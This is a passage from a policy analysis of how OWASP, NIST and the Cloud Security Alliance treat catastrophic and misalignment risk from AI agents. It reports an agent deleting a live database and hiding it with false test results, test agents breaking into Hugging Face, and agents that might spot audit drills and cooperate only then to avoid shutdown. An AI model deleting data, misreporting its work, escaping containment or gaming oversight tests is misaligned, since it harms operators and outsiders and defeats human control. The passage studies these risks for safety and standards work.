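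Replit is also a doubtful example of misalignment. The updated taxonomy lists it under supply chain attacks, although nobody had tampered with anything. OWASP says there that the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and used false test results to hide the failure. It blames poor separation between test and live systems, tools without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. Yet under threat seven, OWASP distinguishes misaligned behaviour from hallucination. It is also hard to tell whether the agent was concealing anything, because a model that invents a database may simply invent test results as well. OWASP released both classifications in the same week, so its volunteers had probably not settled what kind of failure this was.

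Published safety research better explains the content of these entries. Two of the taxonomy's scenarios match experiments by safety organisations, and reward hacking and scheming were established research subjects before security companies adopted them. The ideas may have reached OWASP through the security industry. In 2024, Trend Micro was already writing about "malicious, subverted or accidental Rogue AIs". It took its definition from an MIT catalogue of AI risks, in which misaligned systems may arise through reward hacking and may seek power or spread copies of themselves. Trent Holmes of Trend Micro contributed to the taxonomy, which makes this route plausible, but no public record shows that he or his employer proposed either entry.

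There is no comparable evidence that safety researchers took part. OWASP's volunteers could have written both entries from published work without a safety researcher in the group, and the visible credits suggest that they did. So safety researchers did not win these entries by participating, although they can claim some credit for the ideas. Similarly, NIST used published methods in its misuse guidelines, and the influence of papers there is easier to trace than the influence of comments.

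Commercial interest probably also helped. In an endorsement OWASP printed with the Top 10, the security company HUMAN listed "rogue autonomous behaviors" among the threats it had been preparing for, and recommended its own product.

OWASP's agent guidance has since spread beyond the project. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's catalogue of agent failures refers to the taxonomy and that NVIDIA drew heavily on OWASP's threat modelling guide for its own framework. A safety researcher who corrected OWASP's wording on misalignment could therefore influence other organisations' guidance as well.

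### The language-model lists and a standard for controlling agents

OWASP kept its list for language models alongside the new one. The 2026 edition came out on August 3, according to OWASP's catalogue page (2026), and SC Media lists the entries in order.

| Rank | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
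| 3 | Supply chain | **Excessive agency** |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | **Excessive agency** | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

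Neither edition has an entry on misalignment. Model Theft, tenth in 2023, no longer has its own entry. The 2026 changes are mostly to the ranking, and the one new title, "hidden context exposure", looks like a broader version of "system prompt leakage", the disclosure of a developer's instructions to a model. The new edition refers readers to the agentic Top 10, which includes Rogue Agents.

Steve Wilson explained the list's direction in OWASP's September announcement. He expects security to move towards "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. The list applies the reasoning behind Excessive Agency to agents.

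In the same announcement, OWASP presented the Agent Control Standard, which somebody outside the project had written and donated. OWASP wants it to extend the existing guidance towards "runtime enforcement", or limits that software applies while an agent works. For instance, a guide might advise developers to require approval before an agent deletes records, while a runtime control would block the deletion until it was approved. This would restrain a misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one. OWASP's description mentions agentic risks, identity, governance and testing, but not misalignment or catastrophic misuse, and it doesn't identify the donor.

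The donation suggests another way for safety researchers to take part. An organisation that has already written controls, as the SL5 Task Force has, could offer OWASP the finished text instead of arguing for single sentences in somebody else's draft. OWASP would still have to accept the controls, and ones for keeping agents within limits would suit its readers much better than ones for shielding buildings.

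### The Hugging Face break-in and the scale of harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is a better example of rogue agents than the Replit failure because the agents' conduct fits the reward hacking in OWASP's tenth entry, and no outsider had instructed them to attack.

The break-in has had no visible effect on OWASP's texts. The agentic Top 10 came out seven months before it, and OWASP's page for the list, OWASP (2025), still shows the December edition. The 2026 list for language models appeared about three weeks after the break-in, when its ranking was probably complete. Neither its catalogue page nor the September announcement mentions Hugging Face. The Agent Control Standard followed in September, and OWASP doesn't connect it to the break-in either.

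A revision would have to address victims who don't run the agent. OWASP wrote the taxonomy for "builders and defenders of agentic applications", and most of its advice is about how operators can limit their own agents. That was useful for OpenAI, but Hugging Face could not have reduced the permissions of another company's agents or switched them off.

Most of the harm that OWASP describes falls on one organisation or its customers. Under threat seven, it lists fraud, unauthorised transactions, illicit purchases and damage to reputation. PointGuard AI's summary of Rogue Agents lists data leaks, misinformation and sabotage of operations, with greater severity for agents that spread themselves or run critical systems. OWASP also applies the word "catastrophic" to a fairly ordinary incident, the Amazon Q case, in which an attacker slipped an instruction to wipe users' computers into a software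 update, and the instruction failed to work as intended. TechRepublic describes larger harms, such as agents manipulating financial markets or sabotaging infrastructure, but it is referring to compromised agents.

Only one of the taxonomy's scenarios for threat seven, the doubtful drone story, involves a death. Biological weapons and mass casualties don't appear in threat seven or in the available accounts of Rogue Agents. OWASP now accepts that an AI system can be the adversary, a possibility it excluded from its list in 2023, but it still plans mainly for adversaries that can ruin a company.

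## NIST's cybersecurity profile and agent security work, 2025 to 2026

Like OWASP, NIST wrote mainly for organisations that want to protect themselves when it drafted a cybersecurity profile for AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) advises any organisation that builds AI, uses it, or may face attackers who use it. NIST published the preliminary draft on December 16, 2025. About three weeks later, another part of NIST asked the public about the security of AI agents. Its notice mentioned "catastrophic harms to public safety", and the profile contains nothing comparable.

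### Three areas and 106 outcomes

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, is a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk. It lists 106 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, such as keeping an inventory of its software, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile goes through all 106 and considers each in three areas:

- *Secure* covers the protection of an organisation's AI systems, including the data and suppliers they depend on.
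- *Defend* covers the use of AI in the organisation's own cyber defence, for example to sort real threats from false alarms.
- *Thwart* covers preparation for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails or new malware.

Two of the draft's nine authors work in NIST's cybersecurity division and the other seven came from MITRE. One of the seven, Marissa Dotter, is probably the Dotter who co-wrote the 2026 account of how ATLAS grew. The draft cites ATLAS throughout and OWASP even more often. It lists OWASP's entry on supply chains as a reference for dozens of outcomes, including the one about understanding the organisation's mission, to which the entry has little obvious relevance. A change to an OWASP list can therefore reach readers of NIST's guidance without anyone submitting a comment to NIST.

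Before releasing the draft, NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April, and ran a public working session on each of the three areas in August and September. Megas and colleagues thank the "many stakeholders" who took part but don't name them, so the document doesn't show whether any were safety researchers.

### From a general outcome to advice on AI

The profile's method is easiest to see in a single row. Outcome PR.PS-05 is that an organisation prevents the installation and execution of unauthorised software, which was good advice long before anyone used AI agents. The draft adds the following:

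| Area | Priority | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| All three | None given | Let no system download or run code automatically. Scan all software and check where it came from. |
| Secure | 2 | Restrict or forbid an agent's ability to run arbitrary code, confine it to a sandbox, or require approval and monitoring. |
| Defend | 2 | Keep unapproved models and agent scripts out of the systems used for defence. |
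| Thwart | 1 | Set strict rules for installing software on live systems, because attackers can use AI to produce malicious packages. |

Priority 1 is the most urgent. Priority 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low priority. They call the ranking subjective and expect organisations to adjust it. The row also cites controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, so readers can look up how to put the outcome into practice.

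Like OWASP's remedies for Excessive Agency, the advice under Secure would also restrain a disobedient agent. But it would be hard to audit, because it ranges from monitoring to a complete ban and leaves the choice to the organisation.

In many rows of NIST's profile, the only advice is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that NIST found nothing specific to AI. The row on physical access is one of these and has priority 3 under Secure, whereas the SL5 overlay has some of its strictest requirements there. The row on cybersecurity in human resources has priority 1, but its advice is that staff should understand a model's limitations. The overlay addresses the risk that a foreign intelligence service might recruit a staff member.

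### What the draft contains on catastrophic risk

The draft contains no catastrophic-risk provision. Some passages come close enough that a small change of wording would have mattered.

| Subject | Nearest passage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A model is generally as sensitive as its data | Any mention of weights |
| Frontier developers | The intended readers include any organisation developing AI | Separate advice for the most capable models |
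| State attackers | AI can help defenders profile "advanced persistent threats" | A requirement to withstand them |
| Loss of control | Organisations should monitor autonomous AI for anomalies | An AI system with objectives of its own |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Attacks that use AI can affect physical equipment | Weapons and casualties |

The passage on sensitivity is the most important. Megas and colleagues write that, in general, a model is as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach while in use. This rule suits a hospital whose model has learned from patient records, but it works badly for a frontier model trained largely on public web pages, which would count as barely sensitive even if it could help somebody build a weapon. RAND's case for guarding weights depends on what a model can do. A safety researcher could have asked NIST to add "and the harm its capabilities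 could cause", which would have given an organisation a reason to protect the model itself.

"Advanced persistent threat" is the security industry's term for a skilled attacker who stays in a network for a long time, often on behalf of a state. The draft uses it only in a list of things AI might help defenders study. Megas and colleagues describe AI agents that carry out an attack in successive phases, mapping a network, exploiting a weakness, stealing passwords, moving between systems and collecting data. They cite Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign is the draft's best example of a state attacker, but the draft does not mention the state's involvement. That omission is reasonable if the aim is to help companies recognise the technique. But how much protection an organisation needs depends heavily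 on who is attacking it, and the draft gives no security levels comparable to RAND's.

To address loss of control, the draft recommends that organisations give each AI system its own traceable identity, log its traffic separately from that of people, and make a human responsible for its actions. If something goes wrong, they should reduce the system's access to data, tools and networks and restore an earlier version of the model. Megas and colleagues also warn that incidents started by AI can move faster than people can respond. Seven months later, OpenAI's test agents showed the value of such precautions by breaking into Hugging Face.

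However, the draft traces unwanted behaviour to manipulation, unfamiliar input or general unpredictability. For example, it says organisations should consider the "uncertainties around autonomous behaviors" alongside other threats, but its example is an agent that somebody manipulates into running code. It doesn't cover an agent with the wrong objective, so these measures count as protection against conventional threats. The draft uses the word "alignment" once in a relevant sense, when it recommends checking a supplier's AI for "ethical alignment" before using it for cyber defence, but it doesn't explain what the check would involve.

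The document does not cover mass-casualty misuse, because its scope excludes "considerations beyond cybersecurity". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would be a more natural place for the topic, since that framework covers the responsible use of AI in general. NIST was already revising it under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, so a safety group concerned mainly with biological weapons would have done better to work on that revision.

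### Safety research in the references

The profile's reference list includes *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage and many co-authors. The report came partly from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, both founded out of concern about catastrophe. Megas and colleagues say that the listed works informed the profile, but they don't tie this report to any particular row, so the link is only to the profile as a whole. The profile has no provision on catastrophic risk.

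The draft makes far more use of a paper by Rodriguez and colleagues, citing it for dozens of outcomes. The paper gives a framework for judging how much AI could help with each stage of a cyberattack. Rodriguez and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which tests its models for dangerous capabilities, so the paper is an example of frontier safety work reaching NIST through an AI company. NIST uses it for conventional purposes, such as deciding how quickly to fix vulnerabilities.

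The draft also had gaps that outsiders could fill. Many rows under Thwart list AI-specific references as "pending additional inputs", and NIST asked reviewers to suggest references and explain why they mattered. For the row on protecting stored data, someone could have proposed the RAND report, which NIST had already cited in its misuse guidelines. The proposal would have needed little negotiation, but a reference is a much weaker recommendation than a control.

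It will be hard to find out whether anybody did this. The comment period closed on January 30, 2026, and NIST committed only to releasing comments under the Freedom of Information Act, so somebody would have to request them.

### From the January workshop to the spring sessions

NIST discussed the draft with people from government, industry and academia on January 14, 2026. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, report these key themes:

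- governance challenges
- how stable the profile would remain over time
- the parts of AI systems that attackers can reach
- the need for consistent terms
- guidance based on specific risks, with use cases to make the profile easier to apply
- opportunities to use AI in defence

These are mostly the concerns of people who will have to use the document. A company planning to reorganise its security programme around a profile wants to know that NIST won't rewrite it in a year. Catastrophic risk isn't among the themes, though a participant may have raised it, since a list of key themes leaves out points that only one or two people made.

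NIST held three more online sessions in April and May, the second on extending the technical content. In mid-November 2026 it was still reviewing comments and had not issued the next draft, so it could still include the half-line on dangerous capabilities.

### The control overlays

NIST presents the profile and its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as complementary. The profile lists outcomes, and the overlays are meant to supply the controls for achieving them. For example, an organisation could use the profile to decide that it must restrict its agents' ability to run code, then use the overlay on agents to find the specific safeguards.

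In the profile, Megas and colleagues list only the overlays for generative AI, predictive AI and agents, all written from the user's perspective. The description doesn't mention model weights, state attackers, loss of control or mass casualties. It also omits the overlay for AI developers. A requirement to protect frontier weights would make the most sense in that overlay, because a company that rents a model has no weights to protect.

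In its discussion draft of the overlay for predictive models, NIST assumed a "moderate" baseline. Under the federal standard for sorting systems by risk, a moderate system is one whose failure would have a serious adverse effect. The next category up, "high", covers severe or catastrophic effects, including loss of life, and has been part of NIST's security catalogue for two decades. Even the high category concerns harm to an organisation's operations and assets, or to individuals, and NIST didn't design it with a stolen frontier model in mind. The SL5 Task Force chose a much more demanding baseline for the same catalogue.

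NIST could still issue a stronger overlay for agents or developers. It could add a control against self-exfiltration to either one without changing the format.

### What "catastrophic harms" means in the questions on agents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, wrote the questions on agents. In its January 2026 notice, NIST wrote that security vulnerabilities in agents might pose future risks to critical infrastructure or risks of "catastrophic harms to public safety". By this it meant harm through the development and use of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, "or other analogous threats".

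In that sentence the danger comes from a *vulnerability*, though NIST doesn't describe how a vulnerability in an agent would lead to a weapon. An attacker might hijack an agent that controls laboratory equipment, or a user might get past the safeguards of an agent with dangerous knowledge of chemistry. Tighter permissions would help in the first case, but protection in the second depends on how the developer trained and tested the model.

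The passage on uncompromised models that "pursue misaligned objectives" comes a paragraph later and concerns harm to confidentiality, availability or integrity, the three things that information security normally protects. NIST thus connected weapons with vulnerabilities, and misaligned objectives with ordinary security failures. It did not connect misaligned objectives with mass casualties, the combination that worries many safety researchers most. The notice still went further than the Cyber AI Profile, which covered neither.

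NIST also limited what it wanted to hear. Responses had to concern agents that can change something outside themselves, and it did not want feedback on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks. Several of its questions nevertheless suited safety researchers:

- How do the threats differ between agents that a company uses internally and agents that it releases?
- How might safeguards need to change as agents become more capable?
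- How could an operator restrict an agent's environment, and undo a sequence of unwanted actions?
- How should operators manage an agent's dealings with people who aren't using it, and with other agents?

The first question matters because an AI company may run its most capable model only for its own researchers, as the SL5 standard assumes, and then no customer would see how it behaves. The last question anticipates the break-in at Hugging Face, which wasn't using OpenAI's agents. NIST asked respondents with little time to prioritize nine of its questions, which included only the third of these four. The nine also covered how threats are likely to evolve, so a respondent could have raised more capable agents there.

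A security vendor could answer most of the nine questions from its work with customers, such as which controls improve an agent's security and how to monitor the environment it operates in. A safety group would usually know less about customers' systems and more about models whose own objectives cause security problems. Their answers would probably differ as a result, but that expectation isn't evidence of what either group asked for.

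NIST listed Peter Cihon, a senior adviser at CAISI, as the contact for the notice. In 2019, a researcher of the same name urged AI researchers to join standards bodies. If they are the same person, someone with a stated concern about advanced AI was working inside NIST on its most relevant consultation, which would be a more direct route to influence than submitting a comment. That still wouldn't show that he influenced the passage on misaligned objectives, since the contact for a notice didn't necessarily write it.

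### Responses, and what followed

The comment period closed on March 9, 2026. NIST committed to posting the comments, so they can be tested in the same way as the Johns Hopkins comment of 2024. The test requires a guideline to compare them with and a distinctive proposal to look for, such as a request to test agents for hidden objectives before internal use.

NIST's summary of the responses is a poor source on such requests, because its abstract concentrates on points of wide agreement, and a proposal from only two or three safety groups can't be a point of wide agreement.

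NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, which supports industry-led standards. This gives safety groups another reason to take part in bodies such as OWASP and CoSAI, since NIST may rely on industry to draft the standards.

The most relevant later document is the October 2026 advice on rogue agents from NIST and two US security agencies. With prompt injection excluded, its subject is close to the third category in the January notice, models that cause harm although nobody has compromised them. The January notice contained questions about such models, and by October there was advice for operators. That advice counts as a catastrophic-risk provision if it treats the agent as a possible adversary rather than as faulty software, the same distinction that kept Excessive Agency on the conventional side.

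Safety groups may have contributed to this change, but an obvious rival explanation is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, between the comment deadline and the October document. The break-in gave any security agency reason to write about agents that attack without instructions from an outsider. NIST would very likely have addressed the subject even if no safety researcher had answered its questions.

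### The loss of "Safety"

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The department did not include loss of control among its examples. The focus on demonstrable risks resembles the rule NIST used to leave speculative risks out of its Generative AI Profile in 2024. In May 2026, "Safety" was also removed from the name of the consortium of outside organisations that works with the Center.

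The renamed Center wrote the notice that mentions both catastrophic weapons and misaligned objectives, although its new name suggests that NIST had dropped the subject. Under its old name, the institute had drafted misuse guidelines that covered weapons in far more detail but left out models that evade control on their own. The Center therefore showed more interest in loss of control after the name change than before it, at least in the questions it asked. In January 2026, NIST cited the second draft of those guidelines as a current resource, though it described them only as covering risks that include the misuse of agents for offensive cyber operations.

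NIST's reasons for its work had changed more than the subjects. It wrote in the notice that weak security threatens public safety, but also undermines consumer confidence, slows the adoption of AI and holds back American competitiveness. The statute it relied on was less commercial, directing NIST to support research and best practices for AI, including "safety and robustness to adversarial attacks". A safety researcher could use either justification, for instance by arguing that companies won't buy agents that might attack others. The commercial argument is weaker for dangers that don't put customers off, such as the theft of a model that still works for its paying customers.

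### "Super Intelligence" on the project page

By mid-November 2026, NIST's Cyber AI Profile had become the *Cyber SI Profile*, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". In safety research, superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. A security profile for such systems would have to consider whether the system itself might defeat the safeguards.

NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" (super intelligence) but kept the same three areas: the cybersecurity of SI systems, attacks that use SI, and defence that uses SI. The page describes "Generative SI" as producing text, images and videos, which ordinary chatbots and image generators already do. There is no new draft, since the comments under review concern the December 2025 document. In that document, Megas and colleagues deliberately left "AI" undefined and gave search engines, recommendation systems and scheduling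 software as examples. They also mentioned restaurants that use AI to forecast demand. If the new term simply replaces the old one, it covers all of these ordinary uses.

NIST changed "AI" to "SI" because of the executive order of September 29, which is also why the overlay project has a new title. NIST now uses the new term even for events before the order. It calls the working sessions of April and May 2026 "Cyber SI Profile" sessions, and the page now says that discussions with the cybersecurity community "strongly suggest" a need for guidance on SI, where the December draft said AI.

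## The Cloud Security Alliance's grant-funded annex on catastrophic risk, 2026

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance announced that it would write controls specifically for catastrophic AI risk, with support from a philanthropic funder. NIST's Cyber AI Profile contains no such controls. The Alliance plans to add them to a catalogue it already maintains and test them in real audits. A company might then have to show an auditor that it could stop an AI system that had escaped human control.

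### From a written control to a registry entry

The catalogue is the AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) first released in July 2025. Version 1.1 has 247 controls in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The matrix includes the Alliance's existing controls for cloud services, so a company that already follows those has fewer left to adopt.

Some of the controls are about company procedures. Control A&A-01, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), covers audit policies and procedures and begins "Establish, document, approve, communicate, apply". An auditor can check much of this by asking for the policy and the record of its approval. Other controls are technical, such as MDS-13, which is about saving models securely because opening a tampered model file can run hidden code.

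The matrix assigns responsibilities to different kinds of company, including model providers, cloud providers, application builders and customers. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) says this matters because several companies often share responsibility for one AI system. For instance, a model developer can protect the weights, while the company that builds an agent on the model decides which tools the agent may use.

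The Model Security domain has thirteen controls and covers the protection of weights. Bregkou doesn't mention state attackers or what a thief could do with a dangerous model, so the protection, as described, is conventional. According to Tripwire, the matrix also calls for regular assessments of an AI system's ethical, societal, legal and security effects. A company could include catastrophic harm in such an assessment or leave it out.

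The Alliance has compared the matrix with other frameworks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile together fully cover 18 of the 247 controls, partly cover 119 and don't cover the other 110. The comparison measures only how much of the matrix the two NIST documents cover, so it can't show whether the matrix addresses the biological and chemical weapons risk in the Generative AI Profile.

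Companies demonstrate that they follow the matrix through STAR for AI, the Alliance's assurance programme. The questionnaire for it has 320 questions. A company can choose among several routes, which the Cloud Security Alliance describes as follows:

| Route | What the company provides | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | Answers to the questionnaire | No outside auditor |
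| Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" | The same answers | An automated system |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 | An information security certificate, extended to AI through the matrix | Independent assessor |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI management certificate, extended through the matrix | Independent assessor |
| Level 2, SOC 2 | An auditor's report on its security controls, extended to AI | Independent assessor |

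The automated check covers only what the company wrote. It can catch a vague or incomplete answer, but somebody has to inspect the company to find out whether the answer is true.

Campus Technology's article on the April announcement, *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI*, described Level 2 as requiring an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Alliance now accepts an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as the starting point instead, which should make Level 2 easier to reach for companies that already have one.

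The Alliance's description of the programme doesn't name any AI company in the public registry, so it gives no evidence that frontier developers use the scheme.

### What the annex is meant to cover

The Catastrophic Risk Annex is a project of the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Alliance set up for AI security and safety. According to the Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, the annex will cover loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour and other "large-scale, irreversible, society-wide consequences". Controls for the first two would count as catastrophic-risk provisions because they concern loss of control over AI. The announcement doesn't mention biological weapons or the theft of weights by states. Either could fall under the last category, and the Alliance wants national security professionals to help write the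 controls, but it hasn't committed to covering them.

The work has three parts. The Alliance will identify which controls in the matrix already bear on catastrophic risk, write new ones where there are gaps, and specify what evidence a company must produce. The new controls will include limits on an AI system's autonomy, rules for the tools it may use, and containment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) gives four examples of things to test:

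- whether an AI system can bypass the human who is supposed to approve its actions;
- whether "action gating", which holds back an action until it meets set conditions, prevents unsafe escalation;
- whether kill switches and rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) work under pressure;
- whether monitoring detects behaviour that nobody planned for.

OWASP's guidance on agents recommends similar safeguards, but the annex would also require evidence that they work. The Alliance lists runtime logs, incident drills and red-team results as examples. If a control required an operator to be able to stop every running copy of an agent within one minute, an auditor could call a drill without warning, time it, and search the logs for copies that kept running.

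These are sensible examples, but they all concern containing a system that is already running. None examines how a developer trained the model or whether the model has learned the wrong objective. The finished annex may include tests of both, since the Alliance was only giving examples.

### Four phases in April, three in August

The April plan had four dated phases. In August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the project again, with three phases and no dates. The project's page, the CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, has a different timeline.

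| Work | April plan | Project page | August announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the controls | June to September 2026 | 2026 to 2027 | First phase |
| Convene the expert group | Not mentioned | June 2026 | Second phase |
| Develop test procedures | October to December 2026 | No separate phase | No separate phase |
| Run pilot audits | January to June 2027 | 2027 | Third phase |
| Publish results | Registry entries, comparisons and a report by December 2027 | Validated annex by December 2027 | Not mentioned |

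Some of the difference between the timelines is in presentation, since the August announcement counts the expert group as a phase and leaves out the plans for after the pilots. But the schedule for writing the controls also differs. In April, the Alliance expected to have auditable wording by the end of September 2026, while the project page shows the writing continuing into 2027. The completion date is still December 2027, so a delay in writing the controls would leave less time to test them.

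It's also unclear how far the expert group had got by August. The announcement said that experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security "will convene", while the project page described the group as already at work. The Alliance's project page and announcements don't name the group's members, only the two co-leads, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, who are the Alliance's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer.

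No draft of the controls appears to have come out since August. Campus Technology noted in its coverage of the April announcement that the Alliance gave no specific control text, and that still seemed true in mid-November.

The group is open to "qualified experts", so a safety researcher could probably still join while the text is easy to change. Members of the CSAI Foundation's Executive Advisory Committee may also join. That committee includes people from frontier AI labs, cloud providers and government, as well as independent experts, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation*. Employees of frontier developers may therefore help write the controls that auditors would later apply to those developers. They know best what is technically possible, but they also have a reason to prefer controls their companies already meet.

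### Coefficient Giving's grant

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the annex's "founding benefactor". The Alliance says the funder backs long-horizon AI safety work, so it counts as a safety-motivated participant. Its grant is the clearest documented link between safety-motivated money and a security body's work on catastrophic risk.

The grant's stated purpose is to support "independent, non-commercial research on the gravest risks of transformational AI". The Alliance gives no amount in its announcements or on the project page, and Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a page about the grant. The amount matters because the cost depends heavily on what the project does. A few part-time writers could produce a list of controls, but pilot audits of several AI companies would need trained assessors, technical staff and probably months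 of preparation.

The grant plausibly made a difference. Customers rarely ask a software supplier to prevent a catastrophe, so the Alliance had little commercial reason to take up the subject. OWASP, CoSAI and MITRE face much the same market and have announced no comparable project. The Hugging Face break-in can't explain the decision, because it happened more than two months after the April announcement. But the Alliance already ran an AI Safety Initiative and might eventually have written something about catastrophic risk without the money. It is also not public whether the Alliance or the funder proposed the annex.

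The CSAI Foundation lists three security companies, Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler, alongside Coefficient Giving as organisations that underwrite its mission. Rubrik also co-founded the foundation's AI Resilience Center of Excellence, which is a stakeholder in the annex. Rubrik sells software for backing up and restoring data, so it could benefit if the annex required companies to be able to undo an agent's actions, though the requirement might still be a good one.

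So far, safety-motivated funding has secured a project with senior staff and a place in an existing audit scheme. That place is an advantage over the SL5 standard, which also has safety-motivated authors and has 43 published controls but no certification scheme. The annex has no published controls, and nobody can adopt it yet. The Alliance has not reported any pilot audits or named a company that has agreed to one.

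### Auditing against an event that has never happened

An auditor can test a company's backups by restoring a file, but can't let an AI system escape human control to see whether the company recovers. The annex's attempted workaround is to test the safeguards separately, as a fire inspector tests alarms without starting a fire.

This works up to a point, and simple statistics show where it gets difficult. Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it survives *n* tests without a failure is:

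(1 − p)ⁿ

After *n* tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate *p* is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Three hundred clean tests of a human approval step would show, at that confidence level, that its failure rate is below about 1%. But if an agent attempts 10,000 risky actions a day, a 1% failure rate would let through 100 of them. Showing that fewer than one in a million gets through would take about three million clean tests, which is feasible for an automated filter but not for a person who reads each request.

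The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An agent trying to avoid shutdown could look for a route the auditor hadn't tried, or recognise a drill and cooperate only for its duration. A kill switch that stops a cooperative agent in a test is therefore little evidence that it would stop an uncooperative one. A better test would have a red team play the uncooperative agent, or instruct a model to resist being stopped, and then check whether the switch works without the model's help. The Alliance's plan would allow such a test, since it includes red-team evidence and tests of resistance to escalation.

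The Hugging Face break-in gives the project something closer to a precedent, since a pilot audit could recreate the conditions and test whether another developer's containment holds. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Downwind AI Escapes* (2026) analyses escapes of AI models as industrial accidents. The comparison is useful because chemical plant inspectors also have to check safeguards against explosions that haven't happened at that plant. However, they can draw on decades of accident records from other plants and a good understanding of how explosions work, while the annex's auditors will have no comparable records or understanding for most kinds of catastrophic AI failure.

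NIST responded to this lack of evidence in 2024 by leaving speculative risks out of its Generative AI Profile. The Alliance has chosen to include them and look for parts an auditor can test. The parts that are easy to test could crowd out the ones that matter most. For example, a company could pass every test of its kill switch and still not know whether its model would try to avoid triggering it.

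### Can the auditors assess a frontier developer?

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes instructions for auditors with the matrix. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) gives procedures for judging whether a company has implemented each control, including those specific to AI. An experienced security auditor could probably use these procedures to check access rights, logs and incident plans at any company, including a frontier developer.

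The same auditor would find it much harder to judge whether a developer's red team was good enough. If the team reports no way around the safeguards, the safeguards may be strong, or the team may have spent two days on the work and lacked the skill to break them. Only someone who knows how these attacks work can tell the difference, and many of those people work for the developers.

The April plan includes training assessors to evaluate agents and their behaviour while running. The training and the pilot assessments are both planned for January to June 2027, so some assessors may be learning the work as they do it. This is tolerable in a pilot, which is partly meant to find problems, but it would be a worse basis for a certificate that buyers rely on.

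Auditors would also need access to models that a developer uses only internally, because testing the developer's products would miss them. In April the Alliance planned to run pilots with AI labs, enterprises and cloud providers, but in August it mentioned only "real AI systems and organizations". If the pilots mostly cover enterprises that rent models, they could show that the controls work for customers' agents, but not that an auditor can assess the developer of the underlying model.

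### Would anyone use an optional annex?

STAR for AI is voluntary, and the annex extends it. The Alliance hasn't announced that it will make the annex's controls compulsory at any level. Unless it does, a company could get a certificate for the ordinary controls and skip those for catastrophic risk. Buyers would then have to ask for the annex, and most have little reason to, because a catastrophe would mainly harm people outside the contract. Cihon made a similar point in 2019 about standards that customers don't demand.

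Some parts of the annex could still attract commercial demand. A bank that gives an agent access to payments wants a working kill switch whether or not it worries about catastrophic risk, so controls on autonomy and rollback have better commercial prospects than anything about models that hide their objectives. Regulators could also create demand by accepting the annex as evidence of compliance. The Alliance intends to align it with the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but that doesn't oblige any regulator to recognise it.

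The planned registry entries and comparisons between companies might create some pressure too. If one frontier developer published a good result, its rivals might have to explain why they had none. But companies that expect a bad result can stay out, so the published results would make the industry look better than it is. The Alliance would also have to decide whether to accept self-assessment. Self-assessment would bring in more companies, but the public would learn very little from a company's own statement that it can contain a dangerous AI system.

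### MOSAIC and the people at its table

Eight days before it announced the annex, the Alliance helped found MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. The OWASP AI Exchange had invited bodies that write AI security guidance to a meeting near Washington, co-hosted by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They wanted to reduce the number of conflicting definitions and recommendations companies face.

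MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* lists eight founding initiatives. Two belong to OWASP: the AI Exchange and the project behind the Top 10 lists. The others come from:

- NIST
- the Cloud Security Alliance
- CoSAI
- the SANS Institute
- the Center for Internet Security, which publishes security guidelines
- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group on the security of machine learning

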